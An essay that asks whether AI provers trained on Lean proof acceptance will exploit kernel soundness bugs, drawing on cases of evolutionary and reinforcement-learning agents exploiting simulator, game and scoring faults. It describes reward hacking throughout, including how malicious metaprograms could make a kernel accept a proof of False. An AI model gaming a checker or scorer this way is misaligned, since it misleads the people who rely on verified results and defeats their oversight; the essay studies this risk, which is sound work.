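# Simulator bugs exploited by learning agents as an analogy for proof checkers

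## Optimizers, simulators and proof checkers

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for outputs with a higher score. Examples include evolutionary algorithms, reinforcement learning, and drawing many samples and keeping the best. An exploit is an output that earns its score through a fault in the environment, scorer or checker instead of by doing the task. Researchers have known since at least the 1990s that optimizers sometimes find exploits. Karl Sims's evolved swimming creatures, for instance, gained speed from numerical errors in a physics simulator.

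Proof assistants such as Lean, Rocq and Isabelle are programs that check proofs people write. AI developers now train language models by rewarding them for proofs that these programs accept. Some people infer that the models will learn to exploit faults in the checkers, much as Sims's creatures exploited faults in the simulated physics. In July 2026, Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The disproof came out of AI-assisted work. How far that case supports the inference depends on how a score guides a search and on what a proof checker checks.

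### How a score steers a search

Evolution inside a computer needs copying, variation and selection. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) explain in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of first-hand anecdotes, that a researcher usually supplies the selection by writing a fitness function, a formula that scores each candidate. For a legged robot, the score might be the distance it walks before it falls. The program copies the controllers that got farthest, makes small random changes to the copies, tests them, and repeats this for many generations.

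Reinforcement learning usually trains a single agent, such as a neural network, instead of a population. The agent acts, a program returns a number (the reward), and the training procedure adjusts the network so that actions followed by a high reward become more likely. When the agent is a language model that writes proofs, its action is a stretch of text, and the reward is typically 1 if the checker accepts the proof and 0 otherwise.

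Only the score connects these procedures to the designer's purpose. A robot that walks ten metres and one that covers the same distance because the simulator mishandles a collision get the same score, so the search treats them alike. Lehman and colleagues add that a loophole in the measure is often easier to reach than the behaviour the experimenter intended.

### From source text to kernel

Here is a very small theorem in Lean:

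```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The top line, up to `:=`, is the statement that, for any propositions p and q, if p and q both hold (h names this assumption), then q and p both hold. The remaining lines are tactics, which are instructions for building a proof. `constructor` splits the goal "q and p" into two goals, and the next two lines prove these using the second and first halves of h, respectively.

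Lean's developers describe what happens next in *Elaboration and Compilation*, a chapter of The Lean Language Reference. A parser turns the characters into a tree of syntax. Macro expansion replaces shorthand with more basic syntax. The elaborator runs the tactics and translates the result into Lean's core language, which is far smaller than the language people write in. Parser, elaborator and tactics together make up the front end. For this theorem the front end produces the following object, apart from a few arguments that Lean normally hides:

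```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) => And.intro h.right h.left
```

This is the proof term, the low-level tree of symbols that Lean checks. It is a function that takes a proof of "p and q" and returns a proof of "q and p". A function can do this because in Lean's logic a proposition is a type and a proof of the proposition is a value of that type.

The kernel is the small part of the system that decides whether to accept the term. It works out the term's type for itself. `h.right` proves q, `h.left` proves p, and `And.intro` joins them into a proof of "q and p". The kernel then compares this type with the statement in the theorem and accepts the term because they match. If the tactics had put the two halves in the wrong order, the term would have had the type "p and q", and the kernel would have rejected it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checkers,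 describes this comparison as the step "where the rubber meets the road". The two types can be written differently as long as they become equal once the kernel has carried out the computations in them, so the kernel has to be able to compute. It also has to check every new data type that a file declares, under a separate and rather intricate set of rules.

The design is meant to remove the need to trust the front end to produce valid proofs. Even if a tactic is enormous and full of errors, the worst it should be able to do is build a term that the kernel rejects. Lean's own kernel is written in C++ and leaves out several difficult jobs. For example, it doesn't work out whether a recursive function terminates, because the elaborator must first translate such functions into a form that guarantees termination. Other people have written kernels for the same language in Rust and in Lean itself.

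Isabelle achieves something similar in a different way. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, explains that systems like Isabelle do not store the low-level proof. They keep theorems in a protected data type whose values can only be derived from axioms by inference rules, and they discard each step after performing it. A sceptic therefore has to trust the kernel, whereas a stored proof term can be exported and re-checked by an independent checker, which is a second kernel written separately.

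A Lean file may contain metaprograms, code that runs while Lean processes the file. Every tactic is a metaprogram, and users can write new ones. Metaprograms can build terms and send them directly to the kernel, so the kernel may receive objects that no ordinary source text would have produced.

### Soundness, and why one contradiction is enough

A checker is sound if everything it accepts follows from its axioms. A soundness bug is a fault that makes it accept a proof of something that does not follow. The standard example is a proof of `False`, which in Lean is a proposition defined so that nothing proves it: it is a type with no way of constructing a value. An accepted proof of `False` is an accepted contradiction, and from it every other statement follows in two lines:

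1. Take any proposition P and suppose h is a proof of `False`. Go through the ways in which h could have arisen. There are none, so no case remains to be dealt with, and P holds.
2. If the checker now accepts an actual h, it must also accept h followed by the step above as a proof of P, whatever P is.

The reasoning in line 1 is valid. Mathematicians use it whenever they dismiss an impossible case, and it does no harm as long as nobody can supply the h. Once somebody can, the checker will certify both the Riemann Hypothesis and its negation. That is why Lean's developers, when they fixed the fault behind the Collatz case, wrote in The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) that a malicious metaprogram could get the kernel to accept "a proof of False, or any other theorem".

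Soundness can fail in the logic or in the program. Lean's manual lists consistency, the absence of any axiom-free proof of `False`, among the features of the type theory. The kernel is several thousand lines of code meant to implement that theory. In their postmortem on the Collatz bug, which skybrian excerpted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* on the forum Tildes, the developers called it "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory".

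### Bugs, bad rewards and wrong statements

Lehman and colleagues distinguish absurdly high scores that come from misspecified fitness functions from those that evolution achieved by exploiting bugs in software or hardware. A misspecified reward is computed as written but fails to express what its designers wanted. An implementation bug makes a program depart from its own rules, as when a physics engine creates energy. In one case of misspecification, an evolutionary search for lens systems met every formal requirement and beat, by a factor of two, designs previously thought likely to be optimal. One of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick, which nobody had thought to forbid.

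The line between a misspecified fitness function and a simulator bug can be blurry. William Punch and a group of physicists used evolution to look for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. Lehman and colleagues count this as a misspecified fitness function, since the physicists' energy model was the fitness function, but one could just as well call it a bug in the model. The answer depends on what one takes the program's rules to be. That is often a matter of taste for a simulator, which approximates nature and simplifies it to save time. It is unusually clear for a proof kernel, because the rules of the logic exist independently of the code, and a kernel that accepts a term that breaks them has a bug.

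Proof assistants are also vulnerable to theorems that state the wrong thing, which no kernel can prevent. Suppose someone wants a verified sorting program and proves that its output is always in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies the theorem, and the kernel is right to accept the proof. The LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* gives a subtler case, a proof that a translation from Python into Lean preserves the meaning of the code. The proof turns out to assume that the code always terminates. If the definitions or statements are wrong, Paulson writes, "the proofs mean nothing". *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, likewise tells users to ask separately whether a theorem has a valid proof and what its statement means. A dishonest author can make the second question hard to answer, for example by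 redefining a term deep in a library or by using characters that look like other characters, and a correct checker will still accept the proof.

A wrong formal statement is like a misspecified reward, because in both cases the machine does what it was asked to do and a human asked for the wrong thing. An unsound kernel is different, and its only direct parallel is an implementation bug in the simulator. Sims's creatures that scored well by toppling over did so in simulated physics that worked as intended, so they are weak evidence about proof kernels. His swimmers are better evidence. In training, the reward usually comes from a script that runs Lean and reads the result, and a fault in that script can reward bad proofs even when the kernel works correctly.

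### The analogy as an argument

The LessWrong post comes close to stating the inference outright. Its writers could not yet name a case in which an obscure proof of `False` had misled anyone, but they expected such cases to become more likely as AI tools grow more capable and have more incentive to cheat on a proof. Set out in steps, the reasoning runs:

1. Optimizers have found rare faults in many programs that ran or scored their outputs.
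2. A proof-checking kernel is a program, and it has faults.
3. Developers optimize AI provers to produce proofs that a kernel accepts.
4. So AI provers will find the kernel's faults and exploit them.

Optimizers have certainly exploited simulator bugs, but the record doesn't show how often. Lehman and colleagues chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submitted in response to a call on the field's mailing lists. People had little reason to submit experiments in which evolution turned up nothing odd.

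There is now more evidence that kernels have faults. For Agda, another proof assistant, the LessWrong post counted 9 open and 74 closed reports under the label for proofs of `False`. A commenter replied that provers were still much closer to withstanding an adversary than other systems, and that Lean's kernel had no known holes as far as they knew. Lean's developers later fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel in one week of July 2026. The earlier bug was probably of little use to an attacker, however. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), exploiting it required a malicious metaprogram running in the same process as the kernel, and such a metaprogram already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted.

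Training a prover on accepted proofs creates pressure to exploit bugs in the checker, and sampling many attempts and keeping the ones that pass creates a weaker form of it. Lean's developers already plan for this. Their manual classes AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed as "malicious", and it lists "unaligned AI" alongside proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions among the situations that call for the strictest checks. This is a precaution, not evidence that any prover has searched for a kernel bug to earn reward.

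The argument is by analogy, so its conclusion does not necessarily follow even if all of this is true. It could fail in at least three places.

One difference between simulators and proof checkers is how much of their possible input they accept. A physics engine can turn almost any set of joint forces into movement that receives a score, whereas a kernel rejects nearly everything because every node of a proof term has to obey the typing rules. If the front end catches the malformed piece needed to trigger a kernel bug, no ordinary proof will reach the bug, however many proofs a model writes.

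The size of the search space also matters. If one candidate in a million triggers a fault, a million independent blind attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. At one in a trillion, the same number of attempts has about a one-in-a-million chance. The relevant rate is how often the trigger appears among the candidates the optimizer actually produces. A model trained to imitate human proofs may never write anything strange enough to trigger a fault, while a model that has read bug reports and kernel source code may do so more often than blind search would.

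The last is reward density, which is how often an optimizer receives a score that reflects its progress, and how finely that score is graded. In a simulator, a creature that gains a centimetre from a collision error outscores its rivals, and its descendants may gain two. A proof checker only accepts or rejects, so a proof term one symbol away from proving `False` scores zero, the same as an empty proof.

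To find out how much these differences matter, it helps to put the same four questions to every case:

- What did the optimizer search over?
- What signal led it to the fault?
- How rare was the trigger?
- Who noticed?

The question about the signal needs care with language models, because a model asked to look for bugs is guided differently from one that stumbles on a bug because training rewarded it. The question of who noticed is complicated by the cases nobody noticed, which are missing from the record. Anyone who watches a video of a simulated creature can see that it is moving in an impossible way, but errors in a proof are harder to see, and some proofs are now too long for anyone to read. When Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis on 20 November 2026, he supplied about 17 million lines of Lean code, as the Hindustan Times reported in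 *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and declared "full confidence" in the result. A false lemma in the middle of a proof that long would arouse none of the suspicion that a disproof of a famous conjecture does, so the checkers would have to catch it.

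## Physics simulators that gave away free energy

Karl Sims's swimming creatures exploited the way a simulator moves time forward. Because a computer can't follow motion continuously, a physics engine takes the current positions, speeds and forces, works out where everything will be a fraction of a second later, and repeats. This interval is called the time step, and the procedure is called numerical integration. The simplest version, the explicit Euler method, assumes that speeds and forces stay constant during each step. They actually change, so every step ends with a small error.

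Sims's program could alter the creatures' bodies, made of connected blocks, and the small neural networks that drove their joints. It scored swimmers by their speed. Lehman and colleagues report that Euler integration worked well for typical movement but that errors could build up when parts moved fast. Some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the errors gave them energy that their simulated muscles had not supplied, so they swam unrealistically fast.

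### Why a faster twitch scored better

The simplest thing that twitches is a weight on a frictionless spring. Give it a mass of 1, and call its position x, its velocity v and its frequency w (in radians per second), so that the spring pulls it back with a force of w²x. Its energy is

E = ½(v² + w²x²)

where the v² part comes from movement and the x² part from the stretch of the spring. A real weight of this kind would swing for ever with the same energy. Explicit Euler with a time step h replaces x and v by

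x′ = x + hv

v′ = v − hw²x

To get the new energy, square both and add them up:

v′² + w²x′² = v² − 2hw²xv + h²w⁴x² + w²x² + 2hw²xv + h²w²v²

The two terms containing xv cancel, leaving (1 + h²w²)(v² + w²x²). Each step therefore multiplies the energy by exactly 1 + (hw)², wherever the weight is in its swing. Plotting v against wx also shows why the energy grows. The true motion follows a circle whose radius increases with the energy, but each Euler step moves along a tangent and so ends outside the circle, at a higher energy.

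The gain per step is tiny, but it compounds. Here is what happens over 1,000 steps of 0.01 seconds, or ten simulated seconds:

| Frequency w | Swings per second | Final energy (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 12 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 21,000 |

These numbers rise all the way, which matters for an evolutionary search. At w = 1, a weight that swings 10 per cent faster ends up with 2 per cent more energy. At w = 10, a weight that swings just 1 per cent faster ends up with 22 per cent more. If energy turns into speed, a mutation that makes a creature twitch very slightly faster makes it score slightly better, and the program copies it. The search can therefore start from ordinary swimming and reach the fault in small steps.

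This is a model of the fault, not of Sims's own simulator. His creatures had muscles and moved through water that resisted them, and they still had to turn extra energy into forward movement. Drag would drain some of the surplus, and at low frequencies all of it. Even then, a faster twitch would lose less energy than it should, so selection could still favor faster twitching.

Shorter steps help but take more computing time. Halving the step to 0.005 seconds over the same ten simulated seconds leaves the weight with w = 10 with about 150 times its original energy instead of 21,000 times. A better integration method helps more. The version of the system that Sims published in 1994 used a method that estimates its own error and shortens the step when the error grows.

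Later researchers still ran into the problem despite such repairs. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes how Taylor and Massey rebuilt Sims's system in 1999 and early 2000 on a commercial physics engine, usually with a time step of 0.05 seconds. They limited the forces on the joints, but creatures sometimes still evolved movements too violent for the engine to resolve at that step. Numerical errors then accumulated until the creature "exploded", with its body parts flying off in random directions. Taylor and Massey had to add checks that counted the engine's warnings and looked for impossibly high speeds, and they stopped the simulation of any creature that went over the limit. They had similar experiences with other engines and thought that an evolutionary search would "almost inevitably" run into such weaknesses.

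Exploiting these bugs didn't require an enormous search. A typical run had 300 creatures and lasted 50 to 100 generations. The best fifth of each generation passed into the next unchanged, so even the longest run tested at most about 24,000 different creatures.

Even with a graded score, a search can miss some faults. Many of Taylor and Massey's early swimmers gave a single push at the start and then drifted to a halt. They beat their mostly random rivals, so the program bred from them, and the population often got stuck there because no small mutation turned one push into repeated strokes. This kind of search favours small, immediate improvements. It easily reaches a fault if a series of such improvements connects the fault to ordinary behaviour, as in the Euler case, but it may never reach a higher-scoring fault that small improvements don't lead to.

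### Collisions and coarse steps

Sims's jumping creatures exploited a different fault. If a creature struck itself so that the corners of two of its body parts met in a certain way, an error in the code for detecting and resolving collisions threw it into the air. Lehman and colleagues compare the results to "impossibly-strong grasshoppers". They don't say how evolution found the error. Because it required a particular kind of contact, evolution seems more likely to have found it by luck than by gradual improvement, but a creature that thrashes about hits itself many times in a single test, so it has many chances to trigger the error.

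A later case combined bad collision handling with a bad time step. In *Unshackling Evolution*, Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues (2013) evolved robots out of soft materials, partly because they suspected that the rigid blocks of earlier work had limited the complexity of evolved bodies. Their simulator saved computing time by estimating how fine a time step each robot needed. It used short steps for robots with many cells, which it treated as less stable, and long steps for robots with few cells.

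According to Lehman and colleagues, the robots evolved to have only a few cells, which gave them a long time step. Their lowest cells could sink into the ground before the program checked for a collision. The program then corrected the overlap by pushing the robot upwards, which gave it free energy. Repeated sinking and rebounding made the robots vibrate, and the vibration carried them quickly across the ground.

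The step length matters here for much the same reason as in the Euler case. A cell falling at one metre per second travels one millimetre in a thousandth of a second and ten millimetres in a hundredth. If the program pushes back like a spring, the energy it returns grows with the square of how deep the cell has sunk, so a step ten times as long could return up to a hundred times as much. This is again only a sketch of the mechanism, but it suggests why shedding cells could help a little at a time.

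Unusually, the robot's body in this case determined how accurately the program tested it. Evolution could therefore change the body in ways that made the test less accurate, and doing so raised the score. To fix this, the researchers increased the damping where robots touched the ground, raised the minimum size of a robot, and changed how they calculated the time step.

### A fault with a threshold

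In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft on an aircraft carrier. The aircraft hooks onto a cable that runs to two drums, and the software sets the braking pressure on the drums. A good program stops the aircraft without putting too much stress on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot.

Feldt expected this to take many generations. Lehman and colleagues report that nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. The evolved programs were braking so hard that the calculated force became too large for the computer to store. The number wrapped round, like a car's mileage counter that passes its highest reading and starts again from zero, and the simulator sometimes recorded no force at all. Zero force meant zero stress and a perfect score. (Lehman and colleagues call this a floating-point overflow, although whole numbers of fixed size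 are what usually wrap round in this way.)

This fault differs greatly from the one in Euler integration because there is no reward for getting closer to it. If a counter can hold values up to 65,535, a force of 30,000 units gets a bad score for stress and 60,000 gets a worse one, but at 65,536 the counter shows zero and the score is perfect. Anything that improves its score by small changes will move away from the fault, because below the threshold less force always scores better.

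Yet evolution found it almost immediately, most likely because the trigger was common. A program with no upper limit on braking pressure can easily set an absurdly high one, and many of the random programs at the start of a run may have done so. If one candidate in a hundred triggers a fault, a starting population of 300, the size Taylor and Massey used, has a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one that does. The trigger's frequency matters a great deal when the search has to hit the fault directly, but hardly at all when it can approach the fault through gradual gains in fitness. A proof checker only accepts or rejects, so a kernel bug is more like Feldt's overflow than the fault in Sims's integrator.

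Feldt became suspicious because the results were too good for such a hard problem. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the simulator. The episode later led him to suggest deliberately using evolution to find software bugs, and his papers on the idea were among the early works in what is now called search-based software engineering.

### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, published in 2019, used reinforcement learning on a far larger scale. Its most famous result didn't depend on a physics fault, although the experiment is often cited as a case of AI breaking simulated physics.

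In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into an arena with walls, two ramps and three to nine movable boxes, simulated in the physics engine MuJoCo. Agents could push themselves around, grab a nearby object, and lock objects so that the other team couldn't move them. An episode lasted 240 time steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored. After that, the hiders gained 1 point per step if all of them were hidden and lost 1 point if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Agents also lost 10 points if they strayed too far outside the play area. They received nothing for using the boxes or ramps.

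The two teams trained against each other, so whenever one side improved, the other faced a harder problem. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to barricade themselves in with boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers began using ramps to climb over the barricades, and 10 million episodes later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected nothing further. But after 380 million episodes in total, the seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built anything. Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools* reports that they reached this stage after 458 million games.

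The simulator's rules allowed "box surfing", as the researchers called the ride, even though a real person standing on a crate and holding on to it can't make it slide across the floor by willing themselves forwards. The designers had let agents apply a force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground, and nobody had foreseen that an agent holding the box beneath it would take the box along. By the distinction Lehman and colleagues draw, this is much closer to a misspecified task than to a software bug.

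Packt Hub, a technology news site, lists three more surprises. When the game had no penalty for leaving the play area, hiders in rare cases took a box and ran away with it for ever. This too was a permitted move. The fault was in the scoring, and adding a penalty fixed it. Hiders also used a weakness in the contact physics to get rid of the ramps. Engadget's *OpenAI experiment proves that even bots cheat at hide-and-seek* reports that they shoved the ramps through the walls at a certain angle. Seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

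A ramp that passes through a solid wall is an implementation bug, since the engine is supposed to keep solid objects apart. The upward launch is probably one too, though a ramp can throw a fast-moving object into the air without any error in the physics. These are the two behaviours relevant to proof kernels. In a tweet about the experiment, quoted by The Sociable, the company described six strategies that ended with agents using tools "to break our simulated physics", but none of the six in the paper requires a physics fault.

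The experiment also gives some idea of how much search it can take to find a surprising behaviour. At 240 steps each, 380 million episodes come to about 91 billion time steps. The lead researcher, Bowen Baker, told Benson in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek* that about 4,000 games ran in parallel and the whole experiment took five days. The reward was quite dense, changing at every step after the preparation phase, but it gave no credit for dragging a box towards a ramp. Baker and colleagues point out that only a very specific set of actions with the tools increases the reward. Box surfing needs several such actions in a row, and it appeared well over 200 million episodes after the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away.

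The surprising strategies did not all appear in every version of the experiment. When the researchers trained on smaller batches of experience, the agents never learned to lock the ramps. When they removed the walls from the arena, only two to four of the six strategies appeared. Baker and colleagues report when the six strategies emerged but not when the physics exploits did, and they mention the exploits only briefly. One can conclude that a large search found faults in a well-regarded physics engine, but one cannot tell how rare the triggers were.

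### Simulators in 2026

Sims's creatures date from the early 1990s, and even hide-and-seek is seven years old, but recent papers still warn of the same hazard. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for machines that act in the physical world, lists numerical errors as a problem because reinforcement learning can favour policies (the rules by which agents choose their actions) that exploit them. *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping* (2026) makes the stronger claim that learned policies "frequently exploit simulator-specific dynamics". Both warnings are general and don't indicate how often a current engine gives away free energy.

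Some engines now rule out particular faults. One method in the survey guarantees, under certain assumptions, that deformable bodies never pass through each other. Cheney's vibrating robots ran in a simulator with no such guarantee, so they could sink into the ground. Other engines still accept some inaccuracy at contacts. With a soft contact model, a simulated part can slide into a tight hole where the real part would jam, and a robot that trains on that model is rewarded for an assembly it couldn't perform with real parts.

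Coarse time steps are still in use. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (2026) describes a way to test a simulator by looking for quantities, such as energy, that should stay constant. In one training environment, the method can't recover the energy at the default time step of 0.2. This may mean that the simulated motion conserves energy poorly, but it isn't evidence that an agent has exploited this.

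Exploitation is better documented in learned simulators. Some teams now train a neural network on recordings of a robot and use its predictions in place of a physics engine. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) describes several such simulators, trained on 10,000 rows of recorded data that included no falls. They predicted held-out recordings accurately, but policies trained in them fell in all 80 test episodes outside them. Inside the simulators, the policies fell in at most 0.2 per cent of 512 imagined episodes. The failed policies had reached situations 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as those a working policy reached. Reinforcement learning had pushed them towards situations where the simulator's errors favoured them.

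That is a recent and well-measured case of an optimizer exploiting a simulator, but it is a weaker analogy for proof checkers than a ramp passing through a wall. A learned simulator's errors come from extrapolating from its data, and they grow as a policy moves away from that data. They aren't implementation bugs like those in a proof checker's kernel, because the simulator has no laws of motion written into it.

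## Game bugs and how often they are found

Video games are closer to proof checkers than learned simulators are, because a game's rules are code that people wrote. The best-known bug an optimizer has found in a video game is in Q\*bert, a 1983 game for the Atari 2600 console. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes while enemies chase them. Landing on a cube changes its colour, and the level ends once every cube has changed.

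Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained neural networks to play this and seven other Atari games. Each network looked at the last four screen images and chose a joystick movement, and about 1.7 million adjustable numbers determined its choices. To set those numbers, the researchers used an evolution strategy, a simple kind of evolutionary search that dates from the 1970s. It starts from a random network and repeats four steps:

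1. Make 798 copies of the current network and add different random noise to each.
2. Let every copy play one game.
3. Rank the copies by score and keep the noise from the best 50.
4. Average those 50 sets of noise, with more weight for higher ranks, and add the result to the current network.

The copy ranked i gets a weight proportional to log(50.5) − log(i), so the best copy gets about 8 per cent of the total weight and the fiftieth about 0.02 per cent. Only a score's rank matters, so a top copy that stumbles on a million points has no more influence than one that beats the runner-up by ten. One lucky game moves the network only slightly, and the network learns a trick only if later copies keep finding it.

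The team trained three networks per game, each for ten hours on 400 processors, which they treat as equivalent to five hours on 800. Each run made at most a few thousand updates, and a thousand updates requires about 800,000 games.

### Two strange ways to play

In one strategy, the agent collects some points and then stops trying to finish the level. It waits until an enemy is right beside it and jumps off the pyramid, and the enemy follows. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe this as a trade in which the agent loses a life but earns enough points for a new one by killing the enemy, so the cycle can keep repeating. They don't call it a bug, but Lehman and colleagues, who include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, do, because the game fails to count the jump as a lost life. The Atari Compendium, an online catalogue of the console's games, also lists a mirror-image version as a bug and credits a human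 player with finding it.

The other strategy certainly uses a bug. The agent finishes the first level and keeps hopping, apparently at random. The game should move on to the second level, but instead the cubes start to blink and the score climbs rapidly until the time limit, ending close to a million. The previous record for a computer player was around 24,000.

Nobody seems to have confirmed the cause. In 2020 a member of the AtariAge forum suggested a missing bounds check, in a thread that LS650 (2018) had started. The timer that ends the level sits in memory directly after a list of horizontal positions for every row of the pyramid except the top one. If an enemy slips one row too low, the game may write its position past the end of the list and onto the timer, which then never reaches zero.

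Each Q\*bert score below is the average of 30 games by one trained network. The second method is a more elaborate evolution strategy from OpenAI, which the team rebuilt for comparison.

| Method | Training time | Best run | Middle run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple strategy | 1 hour | 8,000 | 6,625 | 5,850 |
| Simple strategy | 5 hours | 263,242 | 16,673 | 5,137 |
| OpenAI's strategy | 1 hour | 8,275 | 1,400 | 1,250 |
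| OpenAI's strategy | 5 hours | 12,775 | 5,075 | 4,300 |

The average score of 263,242 is misleading because scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Chrabaszcz and colleagues report that the network that used the bug still scored low in 22 of its 30 games, although its weights stayed the same and only the starting conditions changed. Eight games at about 980,000 points and 22 at about 2,000 would give a mean of 262,800 and a standard deviation of about 432,500, almost exactly matching the best run. So the network either triggered the bug and scored nearly a million points or missed it and played badly.

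### What human players had missed

The BBC's *AI finds novel way to beat classic Q\*bert Atari video game* reported that no human was believed to have discovered the tricks in the about 35 years since the game came out. This was wrong about the jump off the pyramid, which players had been using to raise their scores.

In an AtariAge thread that mckafka99 (2018) started, a player called FujiSkunk remembered triggering the blinking-cubes glitch often enough to know that it was a bug in the game. It happened when FujiSkunk tugged at the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, hoping to start the next level quickly. But FujiSkunk always died soon afterwards and never noticed the extra points. A player in the other thread had seen the glitch once. Others had played for years without seeing it, and some suspected a fault in the emulator. Within about a month, someone had reproduced it on a real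 console. The Atari Compendium adds that the glitch depends on a slight pause before the first jump after the level ends.

Thirty-five years of play is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the trigger is rare. At least one person hit it repeatedly without realising it was useful. The evolution strategy recorded a score for every game, so it could favour whatever had happened in the high-scoring ones even if nobody noticed the cause.

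### A win by crashing the opponent

In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate AI class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. One student entered an evolved neural network. Lehman and colleagues report that it won many games by opening with a move very far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a forfeit.

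The move was legal, since an infinite board has no edge. The fault was in the other programs, which set no limit on the memory they would request. The network could easily trigger this fault because it produced its coordinates through an exponential function. An internal value of 5 would give a coordinate of about 148, and a value of 10 about 22,000. At one byte per square, a board 22,000 squares wide and high needs nearly half a gigabyte, far more than an ordinary computer had in 1997.

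A win or a loss is about as coarse a signal as a proof checker's verdict, yet evolution still found the exploit. This is probably because many candidates triggered the fault before much selection had taken place, as with Feldt's braking programs, whose enormous forces wrapped round to zero. The exploit also depended on the tournament's rules. A script that rewards accepted proofs would normally treat a crash as a failure, so crashing the checker would bring no reward.

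### The boat that never finished

The boat in CoastRunners exploited the game's scoring rather than a bug, though it is often cited alongside these cases. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that this racing game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for finishing the course. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Their reinforcement-learning agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

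DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward meant to guide an agent towards its goal, and points out that such rewards can change which strategy is best. To avoid this, the reward for moving from one position to another must roughly equal the change in some fixed measure of progress. A boat that circles back to its starting point then earns nothing overall, because its gains and losses cancel. The reappearing targets don't meet this condition, since the boat earns reward from them again on every lap.

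The boat would still have circled even if every line of the game's code had been correct. The case is therefore analogous to a theorem that states the wrong thing, and it gives no reason to expect bugs in a proof checker's kernel.

### One run in three

The Q\*bert paper also reports runs that didn't find the blinking cubes, which makes it unusually useful for estimating frequency. None of the three networks had exploited the cubes after an hour of training, and one had after five hours. With only three runs, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the chance of success is about 1 to 91 per cent. OpenAI's strategy failed in all three of its runs, and pooling the two methods gives one success in six and an interval from 0.4 to 64 per cent.

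Even this denominator is incomplete, because the researchers also tried averaging the best 10, 20, 100, 200 or 400 copies, with three runs for each setting. They also drew attention to this game because something odd happened in it. The other seven games offer some balance. In Seaquest, for example, most runs settled on diving to the bottom of the sea and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. But nobody knows how many score-raising bugs those seven games contain, so we can't calculate what share of them the search found.

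Earlier attempts on Q\*bert are more evidence that the exploit was uncommon. The game was a standard benchmark with a record of 24,000, so no published agent had made much use of the blinking cubes. Some of those agents had less reason to, however, because researchers often cap the reward for any single event. Chrabaszcz and colleagues didn't, and they also let each game continue after the first death so that the agent could learn strategies spanning several lives. How often an optimizer finds a bug depends on such choices as well as on the bug.

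One number would be especially useful for the comparison with proof checkers: how often a candidate triggers the fault before selection has begun to favour it. The paper's figures can't supply it. If a run consisted of 800,000 independent blind games and a single hit were enough, a one-in-three chance of success would imply a trigger rate of about one in two million. Neither assumption holds. The networks improved as they trained, and the ranking gave a single hit little influence. FujiSkunk's experience suggests that the rate among people who keep moving at the end of a level is much higher. The eight successes in 30 games don't help either, since they measure how reliably a network used the bug after training had selected for it. (A proof checker would normally give the same file the same verdict every time.)

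### Anecdotes without a denominator

Reports of most other exploits give no count of failed searches. Most of the anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues collected don't involve software bugs, and they list only six under their heading for bugs that evolution exposed. *AI Finds A Way*, a sequel by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), adds 26 anecdotes from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. The sequel was written partly to verify such stories, but it still describes CoastRunners as an Atari game, although OpenAI ran it as a web game through its own training software.

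Surprises may be common, as both collections conclude, but collecting them can't establish this without knowing how many experiments were run. If the 90 anecdotes submitted to Lehman and colleagues came from 1,000 experiments, 9 per cent of experiments produced one. If they came from 100,000, the figure is 0.09 per cent. Researchers don't publish papers just to report that an agent found no bugs.

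Exploits also go unreported. Lehman and colleagues note that researchers usually report only their final, successful experiments. A researcher who finds a simulated creature exploiting a bug fixes the simulator, starts again and may never mention it. The true number of exploits is therefore larger than the published number, perhaps much larger, and the number of uneventful experiments is unknown. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, which would begin to measure both.

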